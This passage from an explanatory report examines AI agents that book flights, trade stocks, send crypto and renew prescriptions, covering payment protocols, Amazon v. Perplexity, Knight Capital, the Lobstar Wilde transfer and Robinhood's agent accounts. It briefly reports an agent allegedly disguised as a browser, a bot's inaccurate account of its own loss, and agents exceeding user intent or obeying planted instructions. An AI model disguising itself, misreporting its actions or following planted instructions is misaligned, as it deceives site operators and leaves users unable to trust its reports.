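Even Southwest seems more open to agents that search for flights than to agents that book them, since its plugin sends customers to the airline's own site. The stock-trading app Robinhood goes further by letting outside agents place trades from separate accounts.

### Booking without a password

An agent can make a purchase without the customer's password by identifying itself to the airline, paying with a credential that works only for a limited purchase, and carrying a signed record of what the customer authorized.

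Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to let websites identify agents. The agent signs its requests to a website with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key in a directory of approved agents. The signature is valid only for that website and for a short time, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere or the next day. The agent also marks whether it is browsing or paying. An airline could therefore let approved agents look at fares but refuse their purchases, or block a single agent that misbehaves.

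The customer's bank or wallet can issue a payment token, which is like a virtual card and may be limited to one seller and a set amount. A $450 limit would stop an agent from buying a $4,986 business-class ticket, but not a $420 ticket for the wrong day. The token is also useful only if the airline accepts it, and American refuses virtual cards.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records authorization in signed digital documents called mandates. In an example of a purchase under the protocol's first version, with the customer present, a traveler asks for a flight to Denver on the 14th and the agent misreads the date.

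| Step | What happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The agent asks the airline for a flight on the 15th | Nothing yet |
| 2. Offer | The airline puts a $420 ticket for the 15th in a cart and signs it | The airline will sell this ticket at this price |
| 3. Approval | The traveler's phone shows the cart, and the traveler approves it with a fingerprint, which makes the phone sign it | Someone who could unlock the phone approved this exact cart |
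| 4. Payment | The wallet supplies a token, and a separate mandate tells the bank that an agent was involved and that the customer was present | The payment belongs to the approved cart |
| 5. Ticket | The bank accepts the payment or asks for further proof of identity, and then the airline issues the ticket | The sale is complete |

Every signature is valid even though the ticket is for the wrong day. The protocol is good at catching tampering, because the signatures would no longer match if someone changed the price or the flight after step 3. It can't detect that the traveler meant the 14th, because no step compares the cart with what the traveler originally wrote. The confirmation problem therefore remains, since the traveler can catch that error only by reading the cart in step 3.

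The gap is wider if the customer is away when the agent buys, for example because the agent is waiting for the fare to drop below $400. The customer then signs an intent mandate in advance. It can list the permitted sellers and products, set an expiry date and require that the purchase be refundable. It also includes a plain-language description of the request, which the agent writes and the customer confirms. If the agent mistakenly writes "a flight to Denver on the 15th" and the customer signs without noticing the error, the agent can buy the wrong ticket and the record will show that the customer authorized it.

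If the description correctly gives the 14th and the agent buys a ticket for the 15th anyway, the record is much more useful, because the traveler can show that the agent exceeded its instructions. That is relevant to whether a booking bot had actual authority to complete the transaction, one of the questions the law firm Morgan Lewis raises in *AI Concierge Services* (2026). It doesn't settle who has to pay, and a signed cart for the 15th could even hurt the traveler's case by showing that the traveler approved the mistake.

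The refund requirement may be the most valuable part of the mandate for flights because it raises r, the share of the loss that the traveler recovers, though it doesn't make the agent better at reading dates.

These protocols would address most of United's security concern, because the agent would never hold the password to a customer's mileage account. The phone could show the hazardous materials notice next to the cart. The protocols don't address Kirby's commercial objection and probably strengthen it, since an agent that can pay safely competes more seriously for the customer's attention.

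### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

When an airline refuses to let an agent book flights, it is an open question whether the customer's permission can override that refusal. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity raises the same question about online shopping.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in federal court in California in November 2025. It accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, and relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without authorization.

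Perplexity argued that its users had authorized its agent to enter their Amazon accounts. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because the agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's. Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The order was preliminary and didn't decide the case, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold later that month.

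An older Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), helps Amazon. Facebook users had let another company log in to their accounts, and Facebook had sent that company a letter telling it to stop. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough after the letter. It compared the situation to a bank customer who lends a friend the key to a safe deposit box. The bank can still throw the friend out if he arrives with a shotgun.

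The friend needs permission from both the customer, who owns the box, and the bank, which owns the building. The comparison is less convincing for an agent buying a plane ticket, because the agent threatens nobody, but the principle doesn't seem to depend on the friend's shotgun.

In the same decision, the Ninth Circuit also held that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the computer fraud law, which limits what United's new clause can do. United would therefore have a stronger case against an agent's developer if it first sent a letter like Facebook's or Amazon's. United can act against the traveler without that law, because the contract of carriage already lets it cancel the ticket.

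## Two costly errors by trading software: Knight Capital and Lobstar Wilde

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency and sent its entire holding instead. Knight's software contained no AI, but in both cases the error took effect before anyone could review it.

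### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US stocks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The failure began in Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares they had ordered. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

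In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, which would open on August 1. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth server, the flag still turned on Power Peg.

Code review would probably not have caught this, because the new code worked correctly on the seven servers that had it. Knight had released it in stages from July 27, but that gave little protection if orders using the flag arrived only on August 1. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the failure.

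Knight also missed a warning. From about 8 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out new orders for them long after it had filled them. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own.

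Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. They rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because incoming orders still carried the flag, which now turned on Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's router sent orders straight to the stock market, where other traders accepted them immediately. By the time Knight stopped the orders, the mistake in releasing code had caused millions of binding trades.

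### Limits that apply before an order leaves the firm

Knight was already subject to the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) and which was meant to prevent this kind of error. The rule requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have pre-trade limits, which automatically block any order that exceeds a set size, price or exposure before it reaches the market. Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* reprints the text. The table applies the rule's main limits to Knight's case.

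| Limit | What it blocks | Effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | An order for too many shares | Probably small, since the average trade was for about 100 shares |
| Price | An order too far from the market price | Knight had a 9.5% cap, but it didn't cover these 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened |
| Duplicates | Repeats of an order | Would have caught the error early, since each customer order led to nearly 19,000 trades on average |
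| Exposure | Any order that takes the total position above a set amount | Would have capped the loss, but Knight had no such automatic limit for the whole firm |

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring program sent no alerts and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to memorize them. The program also fell behind when trading was heavy.

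Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. At that pace, even a generous limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same 7% of its position, the error would have cost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker can't satisfy the rule by sending a bad order and quickly canceling it, because the order might go through first. The broker must also keep control of the financial limits, so customers can't raise their own during the day. If trading hits a limit, the broker may raise it but should record why, so a person decides whether a program that may be malfunctioning can keep trading.

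Firms must use their judgment to choose the amount. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, covers the rule in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Some firms still set unreasonable limits, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. FINRA also suggests in the report that AI agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can use, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

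Another control is a stop switch, which halts all trading and cancels pending orders. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight lost about $10 million a minute as the router kept trading while staff looked for the bug.

Stopping would have been cheap by comparison, since Knight's revenue in the previous quarter was $289 million, or about $12,000 per minute of regular trading. On those figures alone, stopping would have been worthwhile even if staff had thought there was only a 1% chance that the problem was real. But someone has to notice a problem and decide to use a stop switch, while a pre-trade limit works automatically.

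### Canceling a trade and offsetting it

Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades. Nasdaq's rule covers trades at prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", as quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012). Because the rule depends on price, a trade that nobody intended still stands if its price was ordinary.

The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks that morning and canceled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). In those six, it canceled trades priced at least 30% above or below the day's opening price. If a stock opened at $10 and Knight bought it at $11, the purchase stood.

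Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Knight wanted to cancel many more trades but the SEC held to the rules. This was harsh on Knight but fair to the people who had traded with it. Someone who sold shares to Knight at $11 may have already spent the money on another stock, and canceling the sale would have passed part of Knight's mistake on to them. According to CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012), the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said that clear rules on which trades could be canceled gave the market certainty.

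Knight therefore had to offset its trades by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. Offsetting is a compensating action, and it doesn't return the firm to where it started. Suppose a program mistakenly buys 10,000 shares of a $20 stock. The buying pushes the price up to $21, so the firm pays $20.50 per share on average. When the buying stops, the price falls back to $20. Selling the 10,000 shares then pushes it down to $19, so the firm gets $19.50 per share on average. The firm again owns no shares, but it has lost $10,000.

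The firm could sell more slowly to get a better price, but it would then hold shares it never wanted while the market moved. Knight seems to have lost money in much the same way as the firm in the example, according to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012). Its buying had raised the price of many stocks, and it had to sell them for less. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by more than 10%.

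Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. The share price dropped 32% that day and another 63% the next, and Knight merged with another trading firm in 2013. Knight said none of its customers had been hurt, but the SEC found that the error gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

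### A tip of 52 million tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched the bot Lobstar Wilde on February 20, 2026, with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana and an account on X. Its goal was to turn the money into $1 million, and Pash told it to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a token named after the bot and gave the bot 5% of the supply. Lobstar Wilde began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who asked for money.

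Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, explained the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The bot's session had crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. The software normally saves important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash prevented this. Pash started a new session and told the bot to read its old conversations.

The bot picked up its habit of tipping people from these, but not the fact that it already owned about 52 million tokens. When a man on X asked for 4 Solana (about $320) to treat his uncle's tetanus, the bot bought about $300 worth of tokens and then checked its balance. It mistook all 52 million for the tokens it had just bought and sent them to him. Checking the balance before the purchase as well would have revealed the mistake.

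The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, reports that the bot put it at "a quarter million dollars", while the transaction record showed $441,788. The bot also wrote that it had meant to send four dollars, which doesn't match the $300 purchase, so its account isn't very reliable.

The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The higher figure multiplies the number of tokens by the latest price, but few people were buying, and such a large sale drives the price down. Pash probably couldn't have sold them that quickly for much more either, so $40,000 is the best estimate of what the mistake cost at the time.

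According to Pash, the story drew so much attention that trading fees from the token lifted the wallet above $300,000 by the end of the day. That money came from luck, not from reversing the transfer. Godbole reports that some people on X suspected a publicity stunt, partly because the recipient moved the money to a wallet that already held $50,000. Pash's explanation is detailed and plausible, but it is the only account of what happened inside the bot.

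### Why nobody could reverse the transfer

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep copies of. They accept a transfer if the sender's wallet holds enough tokens and the transfer is signed with the wallet's secret key, but they can't check what the sender meant to do. Removing a transfer from the ledger would require most of the network to agree to rewrite the record.

A stock exchange can cancel a trade, and a bank can reverse a card payment, because each runs its own system under rules that its users have accepted. A blockchain has no such operator, so only the recipient could have returned the tokens, and he had sold them. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) lists the case as an example of the risk of irreversible transactions.

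A cap of $500 per transfer would have allowed the tip and blocked the mistake, even with the tokens valued at only $40,000. A cap of 1% of the wallet's tokens would also have worked, because the intended tip was less than 0.1% of them, and it wouldn't have required a price. The cap has to be in the software that holds the secret key, because the agent could fail to follow an instruction to stay under it, just as it could fail to follow "make no mistakes". Coinbase, a crypto exchange, lets customers set capital limits and trade-size caps for their agents, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026).

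A small budget limits an agent's losses only if the agent can't spend what other people deposit. Pash gave the bot $50,000, but strangers then added tokens worth several times as much on paper.

### Speed, detection and recovery

| | Knight Capital | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4 million trades in 45 minutes | One transfer |
| Detection delay | Staff saw the positions at the open but took 45 minutes to stop the orders | Unknown, but Pash heard about it from people on X |
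| Limits in force | A $2 million limit that couldn't block orders | None known, apart from an instruction |
| Recovery | Canceled trades in six stocks, and offset the rest at a loss | None from the transfer itself |
| Loss | About $460 million, or 7% of the positions | All the tokens, which sold for about $40,000 |

Knight could recover most of the value of its positions, but it still lost over 10,000 times as much as the recipient got for the bot's tokens. Being able to offset trades does little to limit losses if the software can make 4 million of them before any are offset.

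Detecting the error earlier would have helped only Knight. If staff had acted on the emails, they would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the server before the market opened. Even an instant alert would have reached Pash after the transfer, too late to help.

A cap on the size of each order would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's error but not Knight's, because Knight's router did its damage in small trades. A daily cap on the total the software could spend or send would have contained both.

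### Controls built for people

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compares the risks of AI agents in seven sectors. These are some of its ratings.

| Sector | Irreversibility | Speed of harm | Reliance on the AI model alone for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | High | High | High |
| Crypto | High | High | High |
| Software engineering | Medium | Medium | High |
| Healthcare | High | Medium | Medium |
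| Payments and commerce | Medium | Medium | Low |

Payments and healthcare have the most mature controls, built for human operators decades before AI agents arrived. A payment has to pass transaction limits and fraud checks whether a person or an agent makes it. In healthcare, ordering systems check doses and a pharmacist reviews the prescription, although the review works only if the pharmacist really checks. These systems protect against an agent's mistakes only if the agent has to go through them, and telling it to respect a dose limit does not provide the same protection.

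The ratings are Wang and Saxena's judgments, and the "high" ratings in the last column seem too harsh for software and stock trading. Their comparison lists code review and automated tests as outside controls for software. An agent that trades US stocks through a broker is also subject to the broker's pre-trade limits. The rating fits crypto better, because they find few outside controls there and describe the key that signs transfers as the last control.

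However, the market access rule is designed to limit the broker's exposure, not the customer's losses. An agent could lose a customer's entire savings of $20,000 through a series of bad trades without exceeding any of the broker's limits. The customer needs a separate, much lower limit.

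## Robinhood's accounts for AI trading agents

Robinhood's Agentic Trading gives customers a limit of this kind by keeping the money the agent trades with separate from their other investments. Robinhood launched it on May 27, 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). The app then had about 27 million customers with money in their accounts, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026).

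The customer connects an agent they already use, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. They then open a separate account that holds only the money the agent may use. Robinhood sends a phone notification whenever the agent makes a trade and shows a live log of its activity. The customer can disconnect the agent with one tap.

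A connected agent can trade only with the money set aside for it, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Someone who hijacked the agent could read all of this too, even though they couldn't trade with the customer's other money.

Robinhood promised that agents would preview trades "when appropriate", without explaining when that is. Whether a customer gets a preview seems to depend on the agent. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. Customers can also tell the agent to trade without asking.

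On the same day, Robinhood launched a credit card for agents, with stricter controls.

| | Trading account at launch | Credit card at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk | Whatever the customer deposits | Up to a spending limit that only the customer can change |
| Approval | A preview "when appropriate" | The customer can require approval of every purchase |
| How to stop the agent | Disconnect it | Delete the virtual card |
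| How to undo a mistake | Make an offsetting trade at the new price | Return the item or dispute the charge, if the seller's terms or the law allow it |

A customer could require the agent to get approval before buying a $30 dog toy, one of Robinhood's examples, but had to rely on the agent to preview a $2,000 stock purchase. This may be because stock prices move while the agent waits for an answer. But a mistaken trade is also harder to undo than a mistaken purchase of a dog toy.

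### Options, crypto and agents inside the app

At first, agents could trade only stocks. Options soon followed, and on July 1 Robinhood confirmed that crypto was next, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). By mid-November agents could trade all three, Finder reports, but they still couldn't trade futures, combine several options in one order, or transfer crypto. The ban on transfers rules out Lobstar Wilde's mistake of sending crypto to a stranger.

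On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which work inside the app, so customers no longer need to connect an outside agent. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Customers have to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. In November, Robinhood was still rolling out the same setting for outside agents, so some customers who used them didn't have it yet.

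Robinhood also plans to add Loops, standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, including overnight. The company described the May product as being for "tech-savvy customers" and the September one as suitable for anyone, "regardless of their familiarity with AI".

By November, about 200,000 customers, under 1% of Robinhood's total, had opened accounts for agents. Trades in those accounts came to more than $1.6 billion, or about $8,000 per account. The trading total doesn't measure how much customers have deposited, because an agent can trade the same $500 many times. It also doesn't measure whether the agents have made or lost money.

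### What the separate account guarantees

If a customer deposits $2,000 and the agent buys only shares, paying in full, the customer can't lose more than $2,000, because a share's value can't fall below zero. In the expected-loss formula, the account caps h, the harm from an uncaught error, but doesn't make errors less likely.

One of Robinhood's sample instructions could lead an agent to reach that ceiling. The instruction is to buy $100 of ROAR, a placeholder for a real stock, "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". The customer probably means one purchase on each day the price falls that far. But an agent that checks the price every minute might buy another $100 every minute the price is still down 2%. It would spend the whole $2,000 in 20 minutes.

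The separate account stops the agent at $2,000 of ROAR, and the notifications let the customer stop it sooner. Someone who disconnects the agent after five purchases has only $500 in ROAR. If the stock trades heavily, selling the extra shares right away might cost a few dollars. But if the customer is in meetings all day and ROAR falls another 15%, the extra $1,900 of stock loses $285. How quickly the customer notices the mistake therefore matters much more here than it did for Lobstar Wilde's transfer.

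Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* warns that disabling the agent doesn't cancel or reverse orders it has already sent. The agreement was for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, so the terms for customers may differ. It also let users schedule tasks to run as often as every minute, which makes the ROAR example realistic.

The account doesn't ensure that trades are suitable for the customer. An agent could put all $2,000 into one small company when the customer needs the money for next month's rent. The agent has access to the customer's Robinhood balances, but not to information about the rent unless someone provides it. The cap also applies only to what is in the account at the time, so a customer who deposits $2,000 and loses it all four times has lost $8,000.

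Borrowing can remove the cap. In a margin account, the broker lends the customer part of the money to buy shares. Suppose the agent buys $4,000 of stock with $2,000 of the customer's money and $2,000 of borrowed money. If the stock falls 60% overnight, the shares are worth $1,600 and the customer still owes $2,000, for a total loss of $2,400 plus interest. Brokers usually sell the shares before losses get that large, but they can't if the price drops while the market is closed. The employee terms warned testers that an agent's margin account could lose more than the initial investment. Customers who want the cap need an account that can't borrow.

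A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a stock at a fixed price until a certain date. If the agent spends all $2,000 on one-month options to buy a $50 stock at $55, the customer can't lose more than $2,000, so the cap still holds. But the customer loses all of it if the stock is at $54 when the month ends. Shares in the same company would have gained 8%, and they would lose everything only if the company failed.

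Selling options is riskier because the seller takes on an obligation. An agent that sold a call option without owning the shares could face an unlimited loss, because a stock's price can rise without limit. The cap on losses holds only if the broker requires the customer to set aside the shares or cash to meet the obligation. Robinhood's product page for its agents, *Put institutional power to work*, warns that certain complex strategies, including some that combine several options, can lose more than the original investment. Blocking agents from placing those combinations as a single order reduces this risk.

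### Who bears the loss

Robinhood says in its disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers "assume all risk" for the orders their agents place. It also makes customers responsible for watching the account and checking that the agent works as intended.

This position is easier to defend for an outside agent than for one inside the app. An agent that the customer brings is like a brother-in-law whom the customer lets pick stocks and enter the orders. Few people would blame the broker if he picked badly, but they would blame it if one of its own employees did. For the in-app agent, Robinhood chooses which models to offer and supplies the tools and the interface, yet the product page carries the same disclaimer and still calls the agent "third-party". In the employee terms, Robinhood argued that another company's model generates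 the output and that Robinhood doesn't endorse it.

Other brokers have similar terms. Finder compared the published terms of several AI trading products in August 2026 and found that all leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

| Product | What the customer is responsible for | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Public's Agents | Judging whether a strategy suits them and checking the instructions | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
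| SoFi's Composer | The final decision on every trade | The customer sets rules in advance and can test them on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | All their trading | A separate sub-account, with limits on what the agent can buy |
| Coinbase Advisor | All their trading | The customer approves every action |

Webull, which also lets customers connect outside agents, accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions. Coinbase Advisor is unusual because Coinbase registered it with the SEC as an investment adviser, which gives it a legal duty to act in its clients' interest. Clients still bear their trading losses, but they could argue that bad advice breached that duty.

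A broker can't use a disclaimer to escape its duties under the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal law on brokers, because the Act voids agreements to waive compliance with it. But some duties apply only in certain situations. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. That duty may not apply if, as Robinhood maintains, the agent's choices aren't Robinhood's recommendations.

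The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) also doesn't cover an agent's trading losses. It protects customers when a brokerage firm fails and their assets are missing, up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash. If the agent bought 20 times too much ROAR and the price fell, SIPC wouldn't pay anything, because the shares would still be there. SIPC doesn't cover bad investment advice or crypto held through Robinhood either.

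A customer can still complain to Robinhood, whose support team can compare the customer's request with what the agent did. That could settle whether the agent misread the ROAR instruction. But Robinhood promises only to help resolve the dispute, and in its disclosures it rejects responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions.

### Questions for the SEC

On June 23, 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about AI agents that trade for retail customers (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Some accounts, including Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), count eight members. This is probably because the press release, Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), also names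 Brittany Pettersen, who isn't among the letter's signatories.

The members acknowledged that AI could help investors make better decisions, and didn't accuse any broker of breaking the law. They asked 13 questions, of which these matter most for a Robinhood customer:

- Does a broker keep all its usual duties, such as supervision and Regulation Best Interest, when a customer uses an outside agent?
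- What liability do AI developers have, and when must they register as brokers or investment advisers?
- Has the SEC required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size, or procedures for approving trades and handling disputes?
- Has the SEC examined whether agents with similar training could all make the same trades?
- Could agents act on false information, such as social media rumors or instructions that an attacker has planted?

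On the second question, a human who manages strangers' portfolios for a fee generally has to register as an adviser, but the members noted that AI developers have operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework". A company that sells a general-purpose model may not know that a particular customer has connected it to a brokerage account, and it would be strange to treat the company as an investment adviser because one customer out of millions asked the model to buy ROAR. The case for registration is stronger if a developer markets its agent for trading.

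The members asked the SEC for answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply as of August 13, and none seems to have appeared since. The SEC may have answered privately.

Atkins's other statements suggest what an answer might look like. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a speech published in May, Atkins (2026) praised how the SEC handled electronic trading systems in the 1990s, when it let them operate as brokers instead of meeting the full requirements for stock exchanges. He also doesn't think AI needs an entirely new set of rules, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. He thinks the new problem is how fast AI errors could spread. He has raised the possibility of rules on when trading software counts as a broker, which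 would answer part of the members' second question.

FINRA has written more about agents, but mostly about the ones that brokers use themselves. In January 2026, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* described FINRA's conversations with brokerage firms that were starting to use agents for jobs such as writing software, detecting fraud and executing trades. Ruppert warned that agents may go beyond what the user intended, lack specialist knowledge, and take so many steps that the result is hard to explain. The ROAR purchases would be an example of the first problem.

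Ruppert also wrote that FINRA's existing rules still apply when firms use AI, and that these observations create no new ones. That is clear for a broker that builds a trading agent for its own staff, but it doesn't settle what Robinhood owes a customer who brings an outside agent. In its December report for 2027, FINRA scrutinized AI agents and called for tighter controls on AI, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

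### Many agents buying the same stock

The separate account limits how much each customer can lose, but it doesn't limit how much thousands of agents can together move a stock's price. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". Suppose 2,000 customers, or 1% of those with agent accounts, give that instruction on the same morning, and their agents each spend $500 on the same small company. Their orders would total $1 million, for a stock that might normally have $5 million of trades in a day.

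If the orders push the price from $10 to $12, the agents pay about $11 on average. When the price falls back to $10, each customer has lost about $45. If the agents then all try to sell at once, the price could fall below $10 and the losses would grow. A person who bought at $12 without an agent loses money too. Those who already owned the stock and sold it to the agents gain, which gives dishonest owners a reason to plant rumors where agents will read them.

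It's plausible that agents would pick the same company, since Kim and colleagues found that different AI models often make the same mistakes. Robinhood may add to the problem by making one OpenAI model free until the end of 2026, which encourages customers to use it. Robinhood also announced an optional data service that looks for stocks with growing social media attention, so agents that use it may notice the same stock at the same time.

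For now, the sums are too small to threaten the whole market. Robinhood's agents had made $1.6 billion of trades by November, while US investors trade hundreds of billions of dollars of stock every day. Customers also give their agents different instructions, which spreads out the trades. And people copy each other without AI too. In January 2021, small investors drove up the price of GameStop, a video game retailer, more than tenfold, but most of them knew that others were buying. A customer whose agent buys a little-known stock overnight can't easily find out that 1,999 other agents are doing the same.

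### Is a cap enough?

The case for these accounts is that adults are already allowed to put $2,000 into a single stock or a risky option, and many do. A customer who understands the warnings and deposits only money they can afford to lose is mostly risking their own savings. The accounts may also be safer than the realistic alternative. Robinhood presents them as a replacement for "workarounds or unofficial APIs", and a customer who gives an agent their password might expose their whole portfolio. A ban like United's wouldn't necessarily stop customers from doing this.

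One argument against these accounts is that Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may "move quickly" and be hard to monitor or stop in real time, but in the same disclosure makes the customer responsible for monitoring them. Customers probably can't do that while they are asleep, yet Robinhood advertises overnight trading as a benefit of Loops. Even Knight's professional staff took 45 minutes to stop their own software. A Robinhood executive also said that customers, whether experts or new to AI, are "at a disadvantage" if they don't use Robinhood, which makes it harder to argue that the product is only for people who understand the risk.

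The first case is convincing for a small account that holds only fully paid shares and requires approval of each trade. It is weaker if the customer turns approvals off, trades options, borrows or keeps refilling the account. Those customers need automatic limits, and the broker can best apply them because every order passes through its systems. Robinhood already compares instructions with trades when a customer complains, so it has at least some of the records needed to catch mistakes earlier. In the ROAR example, a rule that paused the agent after three identical orders in ten minutes would have stopped it at $300, even if the customer was asleep.

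## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew a prescription. The system comes from Doctronic, which also runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy oversees the trial and can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI. The Utah Department of Commerce called the trial the country's first state-approved program in which an AI can legally take part in renewal decisions, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

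The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, sets the rules for the trial. It provides for graduated autonomy, which means reducing human review in stages as evidence of safe performance accumulates.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Ana Ruiz lives in Utah and wants to renew lisinopril, the blood pressure drug from the earlier example. She started taking potassium supplements after her last renewal.

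Ruiz confirms that she is in Utah and shares a selfie and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The identity check also stops people from opening several accounts to get the same drug more than once. Under the agreement, she then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the system reads the name, drug and dose. If the name isn't hers, the system rejects her request.

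Next, the system looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. This would catch the outdated dose if a patient photographed last year's bottle after her doctor had lowered it.

A chatbot then asks Ruiz what she takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new medical problems. It also asks about recent lab tests and everything else she takes, and checks for dangerous interactions. Lisinopril and potassium supplements can be dangerous together, so the system should escalate her case. But people can buy potassium without a prescription, so pharmacy records may not show it, and the check then works only if Ruiz mentions it. Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah Medical Board, raised this general problem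 in May (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Unlike a pharmacist, the system also can't measure her blood pressure (Drug Topics, 2026).

If Ruiz's answers raise no concerns, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. In the first phase, a doctor has to approve it before it goes out. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor, and Ruiz can ask for a doctor at any point. She pays $4, and patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit, according to Medical Economics (2026).

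### What the AI may renew

The AI can't issue a new prescription or change a treatment, even to lower a dose. The list of drugs it can renew excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioids, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

News reports and official documents put the number of drugs at 190, 191 or 192. The list attached to the agreement has 192 entries, with combinations such as lisinopril with hydrochlorothiazide listed separately. The state later removed one drug, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. That would explain the figure of 191, while 190 is a rounded number.

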